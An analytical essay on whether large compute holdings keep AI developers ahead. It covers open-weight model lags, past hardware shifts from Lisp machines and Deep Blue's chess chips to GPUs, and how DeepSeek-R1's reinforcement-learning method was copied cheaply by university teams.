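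In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months before it. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months during most of 2025, so the gap in this field had narrowed.

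The gap between open and closed models in cyber capabilities may have stopped narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American government test later found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

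The measured lag of open-weight models depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. On the version of the Intelligence Index before version 5, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On version 5, which relies mostly on private questions and answers, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, and Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best downloadable models scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. A lag of four months on public benchmarks is therefore closer to the low end of the plausible range.

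Chinese developers treat chips as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The fourfold efficiency disadvantage he described would have made the shortage worse. Outsiders cannot check how much better the company's models would have been with more chips.

### Necessary, sufficient or a result of success

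No developer with small holdings leads any of the overall rankings above. Each of the top three companies in version 5 was using more than a million H100 equivalents a year earlier. This fits the view that leading requires a great deal of compute under present methods. Coming within four to seven months of the lead requires much less, at least for a developer that can learn from those ahead.

Meta and SpaceXAI have very large compute holdings but do not lead, so very large holdings are not sufficient for the lead. The largest holdings could still be, since neither company had them. OpenAI probably did, and it is three points behind Anthropic on one index and level with it on another. But Anthropic kept adding compute during 2026, so it may have had more than OpenAI by November.

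Causation could also run from rank to compute, with good models attracting the money that buys chips. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and was using about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of that year. Two years later it was using 17 times as many, which is faster growth than the 2.2-fold a year in another of Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic also sought more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly. Data from late 2026 alone would show both companies with many chips and excellent models, even if the models had come first.

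Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing models from the same developer, which controls for any lasting advantage a developer has in money or talent. But a developer usually gives its largest training run to a method that has already worked in smaller ones, along with its best data and engineers. Some of the improvement that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute may therefore come from the method, data and engineers.

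Export controls help separate the effect of compute on model quality from the effect of success on compute, because they limit Chinese developers' compute for reasons unrelated to how good their models are. If compute were only a result of success, restricting it should have made little difference to model quality. Chinese developers do trail, which suggests that compute has some effect of its own, but they also have less revenue and can copy from the leaders, so their lag doesn't reflect compute alone.

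Reverse causation, in which good results lead to more compute, also matters after a change of method, because an entrant with a convincing result might be able to rent chips that are already running. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic suggests that even a direct competitor may supply them.

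## Earlier changes of method and the hardware they left behind

Nearly all the models in these rankings run on similar chips, so their scores cannot show what happens to owners of existing hardware when a new method needs a different kind. AI went through several such changes between the 1980s and 2020. The sums were tiny by today's standards, but we know which machines the leaders had, what the new method ran on, and what became of the old machines.

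### Machines built for logic

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that people write down. They programmed mainly in Lisp and Prolog, which handle logical expressions well. In 1979 and 1980, people from MIT's AI laboratory founded Lisp Machines, Inc. and Symbolics to sell computers with special hardware for running Lisp. Perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines existed by 1988.

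In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to develop computers in which many processors would run logic programs in parallel. The project helped inspire the American Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The Japanese machines advanced research on parallel logic programming but failed commercially.

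Special-purpose computers of that period had to compete with ordinary ones that kept getting better. In *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how hardware shapes AI research, Hooker (2020) explains that manufacturers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. A special design that took years to develop might therefore be no faster than the next generation of ordinary processors. Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics closed in 1996. Another company, Lucid, sold Lisp software for cheaper, ordinary workstations. A version of Symbolics' operating system has outlasted the company's hardware and still runs on present-day processors.

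The old machines were no more useful for neural networks, the method that eventually replaced symbolic AI. Neural networks need many simple calculations done at once, and some computers of the 1980s were built for parallel work, including the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 processors. But each processor handled only one bit at a time, and Hooker writes that the machine's designers, like those of the Fifth Generation machines, had favoured logic programming. The Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out.

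A Lisp machine could run any program, but this did little to protect its resale value once cheaper computers could run the same programs. The value of old hardware therefore depends less on whether it can run a new method than on what a competitor can buy for the same money.

### Deep Blue's chess chips

The team with the largest computer did not always win at chess, which Sutton cites as a victory for massive search. Cray Blitz, one of the two top programs in the mid-1980s, ran on a Cray supercomputer. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that machines built around a chip he had designed then led the field for about ten years. He began the work as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. His first machine, ChipTest, searched about 500,000 positions a second and won the North American championship in 1987, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of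 the project.

IBM obtained the method by hiring Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989, then applied it on a much larger scale. The Carnegie Mellon team had usually used two chess processors. The IBM machine that lost to Garry Kasparov in February 1996 had 216 chess chips, and the one that beat him in May 1997 had 480. The first version of the chip took three years to design, and IBM redesigned it between the two matches.

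*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the winning machine as 30 ordinary processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. In longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second, less than 1% of them on the ordinary processors.

Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to process one chess position. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue's chess chips did the equivalent of about $5 \times 10^{12}$ instructions a second. IBM lists the machine's speed in ordinary arithmetic as 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second, roughly 400 times lower. That speed ranked it 259th among the world's supercomputers in June 1997, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. The two units are not equivalent and 40,000 is an upper estimate, but the machine probably had no more than a few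 per cent of its chess computing power available for any other task.

The chips were inflexible even for chess. They recognised about 8,000 features of a position. The team could change how much each feature counted but could not add new ones. The chips were also about to become obsolete. Hsu calculated that with newer manufacturing technology, a single chip containing four chess processors could be faster than all of Deep Blue.

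After the match, IBM retired the machine to the Smithsonian. The company says others have since applied the machine's architecture to financial modelling, so some of the engineering knowledge carried over, but the chips did not. Chess programs moved to ordinary computers. IBM had already achieved its aim and did not try to keep its lead, so we cannot tell whether 480 chess chips would have helped it stay ahead.

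### From processor clusters to graphics cards

Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became widely successful only around 2012. Hooker blames much of the delay on hardware. Central processing units (CPUs), the main processors of ordinary computers, are good at complicated sequences of instructions. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a CPU must move this data to and from memory through a narrow channel. GPUs could do many of these multiplications at once.

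Google had large clusters of CPU machines and a reasonable argument for using them. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, Dean, Corrado and colleagues wrote that GPUs of the time usually had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and gave little speed-up when a network did not fit in it. MapReduce, a standard tool for processing data on large clusters, was badly suited to training, so they wrote new software that divided one network among many machines. With it they trained a speech recognition network in less than a tenth of the time a GPU took to reach the same accuracy. The CPU machines were still useful for the new method, but inefficient. When one copy of the speech network was split across eight machines, it ran only 2.2 times as fast as on one.

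Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, used this software for a much larger experiment. They trained a network with a billion parameters on images from 10 million YouTube videos, without telling it what the images showed. One of its artificial neurons learned to respond to faces and could tell them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

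A year after Google's paper appeared at a conference, a group at Stanford and Nvidia repeated the result with far fewer machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes three servers with four gaming GPUs each, or 12 in total, though Hooker's essay mentions only four. The best neuron in the group's network recognised faces with 88.2% accuracy on a slightly different set of images, which the group weighted to make the results comparable.

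AlexNet, the network that convinced many researchers to adopt deep learning, needed even less. Its developers at the University of Toronto trained it on 1.2 million labelled images with two gaming GPUs that cost about $500 each at launch, and it won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. They wrote that faster GPUs and larger data sets alone could improve their results.

The costs of the first two systems in the table are estimates from The Register (2013), a technology news site.

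| Network | Hardware | Training time | Parameters | Approximate hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face detector | 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores | 3 days | 1 billion | $1 million |
| Stanford's repeat of it | 3 servers with 12 GPUs | A couple of days | 1.8 billion | $20,000 |
| Stanford's larger network | 16 servers with 64 GPUs | About 3 days | 11.2 billion | – |
| AlexNet | 2 GPUs | 5 to 6 days | 60 million | $1,000 (GPUs only) |

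On these figures, $20,000 of GPU servers could do the work of $1 million of Google's machines, so the CPU fleet had a conversion factor of about 0.02 for this kind of experiment. This value is rough because the two networks differed somewhat and the Stanford group had carefully tuned its code. Even so, the CPU machines would have had to cost many times less to compete.

Google benefited somewhat from its holdings, since it had the result a year earlier. The bigger Stanford network shows how little extra compute can help when the method is poor. It had six times as many parameters as the smaller one and ran on five times as many GPUs, yet its best neuron was slightly worse at recognising faces (86.5%) and clearly worse at recognising human bodies (74.5%, compared with 80.2%). Coates and colleagues thought they might need new algorithms to benefit from networks of that size.

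Google stayed among the leaders after the change to GPUs, but its old CPU machines were probably not the main reason. It had the money to buy new hardware, employed many of the researchers, and later designed its own AI chips, called TPUs. Andrew Ng, a co-author of both the Google and the Stanford face papers, took what he had learned to the Chinese company Baidu, where Coates and Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia joined him. The Next Platform reports that they started with no computing infrastructure but built a working speech recognition system within a few months, using four and then eight GPUs. A new entrant could move that quickly because shops sold the chips it needed.

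The first transformer was also cheap to train. Its largest gains came later, with scale.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were at a disadvantage in the 1980s for this reason, and gained an advantage when gaming chips turned out to suit them. Symbolic methods had benefited because the programming languages and computers of their time made them easy to use.

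Her more recent example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. Its inventors wanted it to handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together into a whole, which the usual networks have trouble with. Capsule networks use some unusual operations that run reasonably well on CPUs. According to a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard that Hooker discusses, these operations run very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. This made capsule networks hard to test at a useful size. They might have failed on ideal hardware too, but Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer because nobody can observe how an idea would have done with different chips.

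The hardware lottery biases the historical record in favour of owners of many current chips. A method that runs badly on those chips gives poor results in early tests, so researchers drop it, and the list of successful methods ends up containing mostly ones that suited existing hardware. Someone who looks only at that list will overestimate how well a chip fleet would keep its value if researchers chose the best idea regardless of hardware.

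But the lottery also gives current owners some protection, because researchers cannot easily test or sell a method that needs chips nobody makes. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The higher figure is less than 0.2% of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026, so the design cost would not stop a well-funded entrant, but the delay might. Incumbents could use those two to three years, plus the time needed to build a data centre, to notice the method and order the same chips. Hooker adds that chipmakers profit only if a chip's intended use lasts more than three years, so they prefer to design for established methods.

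A new method can succeed on existing chips that the leading companies don't own. Neural networks succeeded on hardware that millions of gamers could buy, while the company with one of the largest computing clusters was using a different kind. An entrant today is less likely to find a better chip that incumbents have overlooked, because researchers now test most new ideas on the same kinds of AI chip that the largest companies own.

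### Whether today's chips would carry over

People who expect large compute holdings to remain an advantage can reply that a GPU is much more versatile than a chess chip. Developers have used GPUs for image recognition, LSTMs, transformers and reinforcement learning, and moving between them did not make the GPUs useless. Developers replaced old chips because new ones were faster, and they would have done so without a change of method.

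Developers can also adapt a method to the chips. Coates and colleagues first ran the main calculation of their network at about 300 billion operations a second, less than 30% of the GPU's top speed. They then made a small change to the network, grouping neurons that took input from the same part of the image so that the GPU could process each group as an ordinary matrix multiplication. This raised the speed to 885 billion operations a second, about 80% of the GPU's top speed. A fleet's conversion factor can therefore improve as engineers work on a new method.

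*The Hardware Lottery* presents hardware as steering research, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware. It recommends that they write software and algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, which would give manufacturers a market. Some manufacturers have already responded to research on sparse networks, in which many parameters are zero. Their newer chips can skip some of the needless multiplications by zero that older chips had to perform. Such adaptation makes it more likely that suitable chips will be on sale when a method needs them, but it does not improve the chips an owner already has, and an entrant can buy the new ones too.

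The methods that have succeeded on GPUs are also more alike than they look. Image recognition networks, LSTMs and transformers all consist mainly of matrix multiplications, so their success is weak evidence that GPUs would suit a method built on other operations. Hooker mentions the brain as evidence that such methods may exist. The brain seems to learn through local changes to its connections, whereas training a neural network adjusts all the parameters together. The brain also does not appear to use all of its connections for every input.

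Chips may also become more specialised. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, warns that optimising hardware for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a method that produces a whole passage and refines it in several steps instead of writing one word after another. A switch to text diffusion should be a fairly small problem for GPU owners, since it too relies mainly on matrix multiplication, but a bigger one for owners of chips with the structure of present language models built into their circuits. A company that buys such chips gets more work from each dollar now but risks losing more if methods change.

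Versatility alone does not protect the value of a fleet of chips. Google's CPUs were more versatile than GPUs and could run the new method, but they did only about a fiftieth as much work per dollar. GPUs would lose value in the same way if someone sold a chip that was 50 times better value for a new method. AI chips have been improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, so a 50-fold improvement is equivalent to about eight years of normal progress. An owner who replaced chips every few years would be used to losing part of that value, but not all of it at once.

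Some of the investment, such as the buildings and their power supply, would survive even then. If new machines needed similar power and cooling, an incumbent could install them in the same halls without waiting for a new grid connection. An entrant who had to build everything would still be at a disadvantage.

### What a few cases can establish

| Change | What the leaders used | What the new method used | Value of the old hardware for the new method | Who led afterwards |
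|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI to neural networks | Lisp machines, ordinary computers | GPUs | Almost none | Other companies and universities |
| Chess on a supercomputer to chess chips | A Cray supercomputer, special-purpose machines | One new chip design | Little | Carnegie Mellon, then IBM |
| Chess chips to chess software | 480 chess chips | Ordinary processors | Almost none | Others, after IBM had stopped |
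| Neural networks on CPUs to GPUs | Clusters of CPU machines | A few GPUs | About 2% by cost | Google and several others |

The chess chips show that a stock of compute can lose its value, but few people would expect chips that can only play chess to keep theirs. Google's CPU clusters are stronger evidence, because they were general-purpose machines and still lost most of their value for the new method.

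The rise of ChipTest comes closest to disproving the claim that the largest compute holdings are enough to keep the lead. A university team with a new kind of chip overtook a program that ran on a supercomputer, and Hsu's machines stayed ahead for about a decade. But few people had a financial interest in computer chess, and the programmers of Cray Blitz could not switch to the new method without designing their own chip. IBM, which had far more money, acquired the method within a few years.

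We can't estimate from these cases how likely such an outcome is next time. If the transformer counts as a fifth change, the old hardware lost most of its value in four out of five. Even if these five were a random sample of all changes of method, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 28% to 99%. The sample isn't random, because writers on the history of computing tend to pick dramatic failures, which makes losses look too common, while the hardware lottery keeps methods that would have made existing chips useless out of the record.

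None of the earlier owners had spent tens of billions of dollars on chips to stay ahead in AI, as today's incumbents have. Symbolics sold its machines to others, IBM wanted to win one match, and Google had bought its clusters mainly for its other business. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an incumbent would replace its hardware today.

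## Reasoning models, a new method copied cheaply

The most recent big change of method came in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to turn base models into reasoning models. They ran this training on the chips they already had. OpenAI released o1-preview in September and a stronger version, o1, in December. By the end of January 2025, DeepSeek had roughly matched o1, and university teams had built partial copies of o1-preview for a few hundred dollars or less. These copies are good evidence that a developer can adopt a new method without large compute holdings, but each started from a base model that had taken far more compute to train.

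### How a base model learns to reason

OpenAI disclosed little about its method beyond the fact that it used large-scale reinforcement learning. A detailed public account comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that *Nature* published in expanded form later that year. They first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, starting from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. They gave it problems but no worked examples of reasoning, and repeated a short cycle:

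1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 problems, setting out its reasoning before the final answer.
2. A program checks the final answers. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs computer code on test cases. Correct answers earn a reward, as do answers in the required format.
3. The training software compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem.
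4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives each answer $i$ an "advantage" $A_i$, calculated from the rewards $r_1$ to $r_{16}$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. The fourth step changes the parameters to increase

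$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model would write answer $i$, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function limits how much the software gains by changing that probability a lot at once. The last term is a penalty for moving far from an earlier version of the model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the rewards. Comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary, which saves memory and computation.

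The method needs a base model that already solves hard problems occasionally, because if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ gets at least one of 16 attempts right with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This is 93% at $p = 15.6\%$, R1-Zero's starting accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but only 1.6% at $p = 0.1\%$.

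Over 10,400 training rounds, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so Guo and colleagues trained R1 in further stages. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then kept about 600,000 good answers from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained the base model on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that people would find helpful. These stages raised the AIME score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, so most of R1's mathematical skill came from the simple cycle used to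 train R1-Zero. They raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 24.7% to 87.6%.

The cycle works best where a program can check the result quickly. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the real programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, only seven percentage points more than V3.

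### How close R1 came to o1

Like DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google followed OpenAI quickly. Before the end of 2024, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with downloadable parameters, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

R1 came closest to o1 on tasks with checkable answers, which its training had emphasised. It scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and had almost the same rating in programming contests. It did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much worse on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). Factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so DeepSeek probably copied o1's reasoning training more successfully than it matched the base model. The figures for o1 come from OpenAI's own reports, because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing the model from China.

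Users rated R1 about as highly as o1. On 24 January 2025, the two models shared first place with a Google model in the Arena ranking that corrects for the style of answers.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's cost in the *Nature* version of its paper. Guo and colleagues used 512 Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The last row of the table gives the company's cost figure for V3, as reported in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. The hours in that row are calculated from the cost at the same rental price.

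| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **All of the above** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| Training V3 | about 2.8 million | $5.6 million |

The new method therefore added about 5% to the cost of V3. The two main training runs took 278 hours, less than 12 days. Ordinary cloud services rent out a few hundred GPUs for that long, so a developer who had V3 and knew the method would not have needed to own any chips.

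News reports often made the gap with American companies look larger than it was. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* set the $294,000 beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about base models, but the $294,000 covers only the further training that turned a base model, V3, into R1. The cost of V3 is itself disputed, with estimates ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

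The $294,000 also leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs account for 10% to 23% of research and development compute. If that share applied to R1, the whole effort would have cost roughly $1.3 million to $2.9 million. That is still little for a company that, according to RAND, already had 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale. The press reported that DeepSeek also had 50,000 newer chips, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion. The 512 chips used for R1 would have been about 1% of them.

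DeepSeek could thus try many methods that failed before it found a cheap one that worked. Anyone who read the paper could skip most of that search. They also didn't need to spend $5.6 million training V3, because DeepSeek let anyone download it.

### Copies for a few hundred dollars

University teams went further and started from smaller free models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 problems, mostly in mathematics, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They then picked 1,000 well-formatted, difficult and varied problems and trained Alibaba's free Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 26 minutes to imitate Gemini's answers.

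They also found a way to make the finished model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, their software blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions.

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used a similar method before R1 came out. *Sky-T1* describes how the team took answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, discarded the wrong ones, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to tidy up the rest. The team then trained the same Qwen model on 17,000 examples.

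Both teams used distillation, so they copied the results of reinforcement learning without doing any. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead reproduced R1-Zero's training cycle on a very small scale within days of R1's release. In their example, two GPUs are used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Zeng, Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to mathematics, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 problems.

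| Copy | Starting model | Training material | Hardware and time | Compute cost | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 answers from Gemini | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | about $20 | 26.7%, 56.7% |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 answers from QwQ | 8 H100s, 19 hours | $450 | 16.7%, 43.3% |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) | Countdown puzzles, no stronger model | 2 GPUs | – | – |

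The cost of s1 is calculated using a rate of about $3 per GPU-hour, which is implied by NovaSky's figures. It covers only the final training and excludes Gemini's 59,000 answers and the team's comparisons with other training sets.

Both distilled models seem to match o1-preview in mathematics, but the evidence is weak. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The two teams also got different scores for the same starting model, 26.7% and 16.7%. Sky-T1 scored 43.3%, which falls between the o1-preview scores reported by NovaSky (40.0%) and by Muennighoff and colleagues (44.6%). The s1 result is more convincing because it is 12 points above the higher of those two scores.

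Outside mathematics and programming, the copies were clearly worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 advanced science questions, o1-preview scored between 73% and 75%, while s1 scored 59.6% and Sky-T1 scored 56.8%. These questions require knowledge as well as reasoning, and a model cannot learn much science from a thousand examples, or even 17,000.

### What the copies borrowed

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their starting model had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. Their results fit this explanation. Only 53.6% of the answers they trained on were correct, yet the model improved greatly. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven and did not clearly improve the model further.

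If they are right, most of the compute behind s1 went into a model that Alibaba had trained and given away. By the usual count of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters takes about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP per trillion tokens, and pretraining uses several trillion. Seven hours on an H100 at 30% of its top speed provide about $7.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, roughly 25,000 times less than a single trillion tokens requires.

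The starting model also had to be fairly large. NovaSky saw only modest gains with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, which often produced repetitive text. One 14-billion-parameter model improved from 42.6% to 46.3% on a programming test.

The teacher models, which the teams distilled from, also seem to have limited the results. On AIME, s1 scored 56.7% and its teacher Gemini 60.0%, while Sky-T1 scored 43.3% and its teacher QwQ 50.0%. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples produced largely with its own models. That model scored 72.6%, well above s1 but below R1's 79.8%. Sky-T1 slightly outperformed QwQ on science questions and harder programming problems, so a teacher is not a strict limit. But none of these results suggests that a developer could overtake the frontier by distillation alone.

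It is less clear whether R1 also depended on a stronger model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denies R1's success depended on rivals' outputs. Guo and colleagues write that they added no artificial data when they pretrained V3, but they concede that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. R1-Zero's AIME score rose through rewards alone, so the new training stage did not need a stronger model, even if V3 had benefited from one.

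### New curves and old ones

Amodei argued in January 2025 that commentators were confusing two kinds of progress. "Shifting the curve" means making an existing method cheaper, so that the same money buys a better model. "Shifting the paradigm" means scaling up a new method, such as reinforcement learning on top of pretraining.

Amodei considered V3 a normal example of the first kind. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that costs fall by a factor of four a year and that V3's lower quality was worth another factor of two, so he would have expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3's $5.6 million was a bit less than a fifth of that. By this reasoning, DeepSeek was at best keeping up with the trend. Lin and Heim use a slower rate of progress, in which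 the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. With Amodei's other guesses, that rate would predict a bit more than a sixth of Sonnet's cost, still close to what DeepSeek reported.

R1 belonged to the second kind, which is why Amodei thought it had been easy to copy. At the start of a new scaling curve, even the richest companies have spent little. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning brings the same improvement. Going from $100,000 to $1 million costs $900,000, which many companies can afford, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs $900 million, which few can. Amodei therefore expected the "crossover point", when large gains were still cheap, to be brief. Several companies could make good reasoning models at the time, but he wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved up the curve.

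RAND's Lin and Heim also thought that reasoning models were at an early point on their curve, and that owners of larger clusters would benefit from DeepSeek's discoveries too. They added that large holdings might matter more for reasoning models than for earlier ones, because reasoning models use more compute each time they answer and because a company that serves many users can use the models' answers as new training data. They rejected the idea that a shortage of chips had made DeepSeek more inventive, arguing that if shortages helped, poorly equipped start-ups would be leading the field.

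A Chinese AI engineer disagreed in an essay that spread widely in China, translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer argued that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached R1's level in 2024 or 2025. In the engineer's view, DeepSeek had used known techniques very well but had not invented a new kind of AI, and it could have built R1-Zero without any data from OpenAI because the research it needed was public. The engineer also argued that export controls might delay some results but could not stop the technology from spreading.

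The engineer and Amodei agree that R1 was fairly easy to make. They disagree about whether such copying would remain possible, and the engineer gives no figures for later, more expensive stages. The essay also acknowledges that teams need "sufficient capital" and predicts that AI will become a competition over infrastructure, which would be unlikely to disadvantage companies with many data centres.

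In a comment in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader points out that Amodei's essay never mentions R1-Zero, which the organisers of the ARC-AGI tests considered much more important than R1. The omission matters because R1-Zero learned from problems with known answers, which are much easier to get than large numbers of worked examples from people or a stronger model. If copying had required such examples, incumbents could have slowed entrants by guarding theirs.

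### Did the opening close?

Nearly two years later, several companies can still produce good reasoning models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi all have models fairly close to the frontier. R1 appeared about four months after o1-preview, and in early 2026 the best open-weight models still lagged by about four months on average. By this measure, the opening Amodei described did not close rapidly.

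Other measures fit his forecast better. The lag is longer in hacking skills and on tests with private questions. DeepSeek fell from a tie for first place on Arena in January 2025 to below 20th in November 2026. The drop in rank exaggerates the change in quality, because one company can fill several places with different models. But no Chinese company has a model that matches the leaders overall, as R1 briefly did.

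The conditions behind Amodei's forecast largely came about. Spending on reinforcement learning rose steeply. The experiments in a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times as many as R1 and R1-Zero together. Amodei also expected the gap in chips to grow, and OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, according to Epoch AI. He seems to have been right that costs would grow but wrong about how quickly they would exclude others.

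One explanation is that followers' costs did not have to rise as fast as leaders'. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the GPU rental price used for R1 and 30% of an H100's top speed, that would cost roughly $11 million, about twice as much as V3. The figure leaves out experiments and may not include all the reinforcement learning, but many companies could afford several times as much. Better methods also reduced followers' costs. If costs fell by a factor of four a year, Amodei's own rate, a result that cost $294,000 in January 2025 would have cost about $23,000 by November 2026.

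Performance ceilings may also have helped followers. If reinforcement learning follows the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, a leader near the ceiling on one type of task gains little from ten times the compute, and a follower can catch up on that task type. Distillation is a third possible explanation. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed, because the leaders and most followers do not publish what they spend on reinforcement learning.

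Small teams never fully caught up with the leading developers, so the university copies do not show that these teams had a lasting chance to compete. Even in January 2025, s1 was about 23 points behind both o1 and R1 on AIME. No university team is near the top of the late 2026 rankings.

### Getting in and staying ahead

To build a reasoning model in early 2025, a developer needed a strong base model, a few hundred thousand dollars and the knowledge that the method worked. The base model was by far the most expensive part, but Alibaba and DeepSeek gave theirs away. Cheap entry therefore depended on decisions that other companies could reverse. Google let Muennighoff and colleagues see Gemini's reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's. If companies stopped releasing base models and showing their models' reasoning, university teams would lose the cheapest route. A company able to spend $11 million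 on its own base model would lose much less, because R1-Zero was trained without examples of another model's reasoning.

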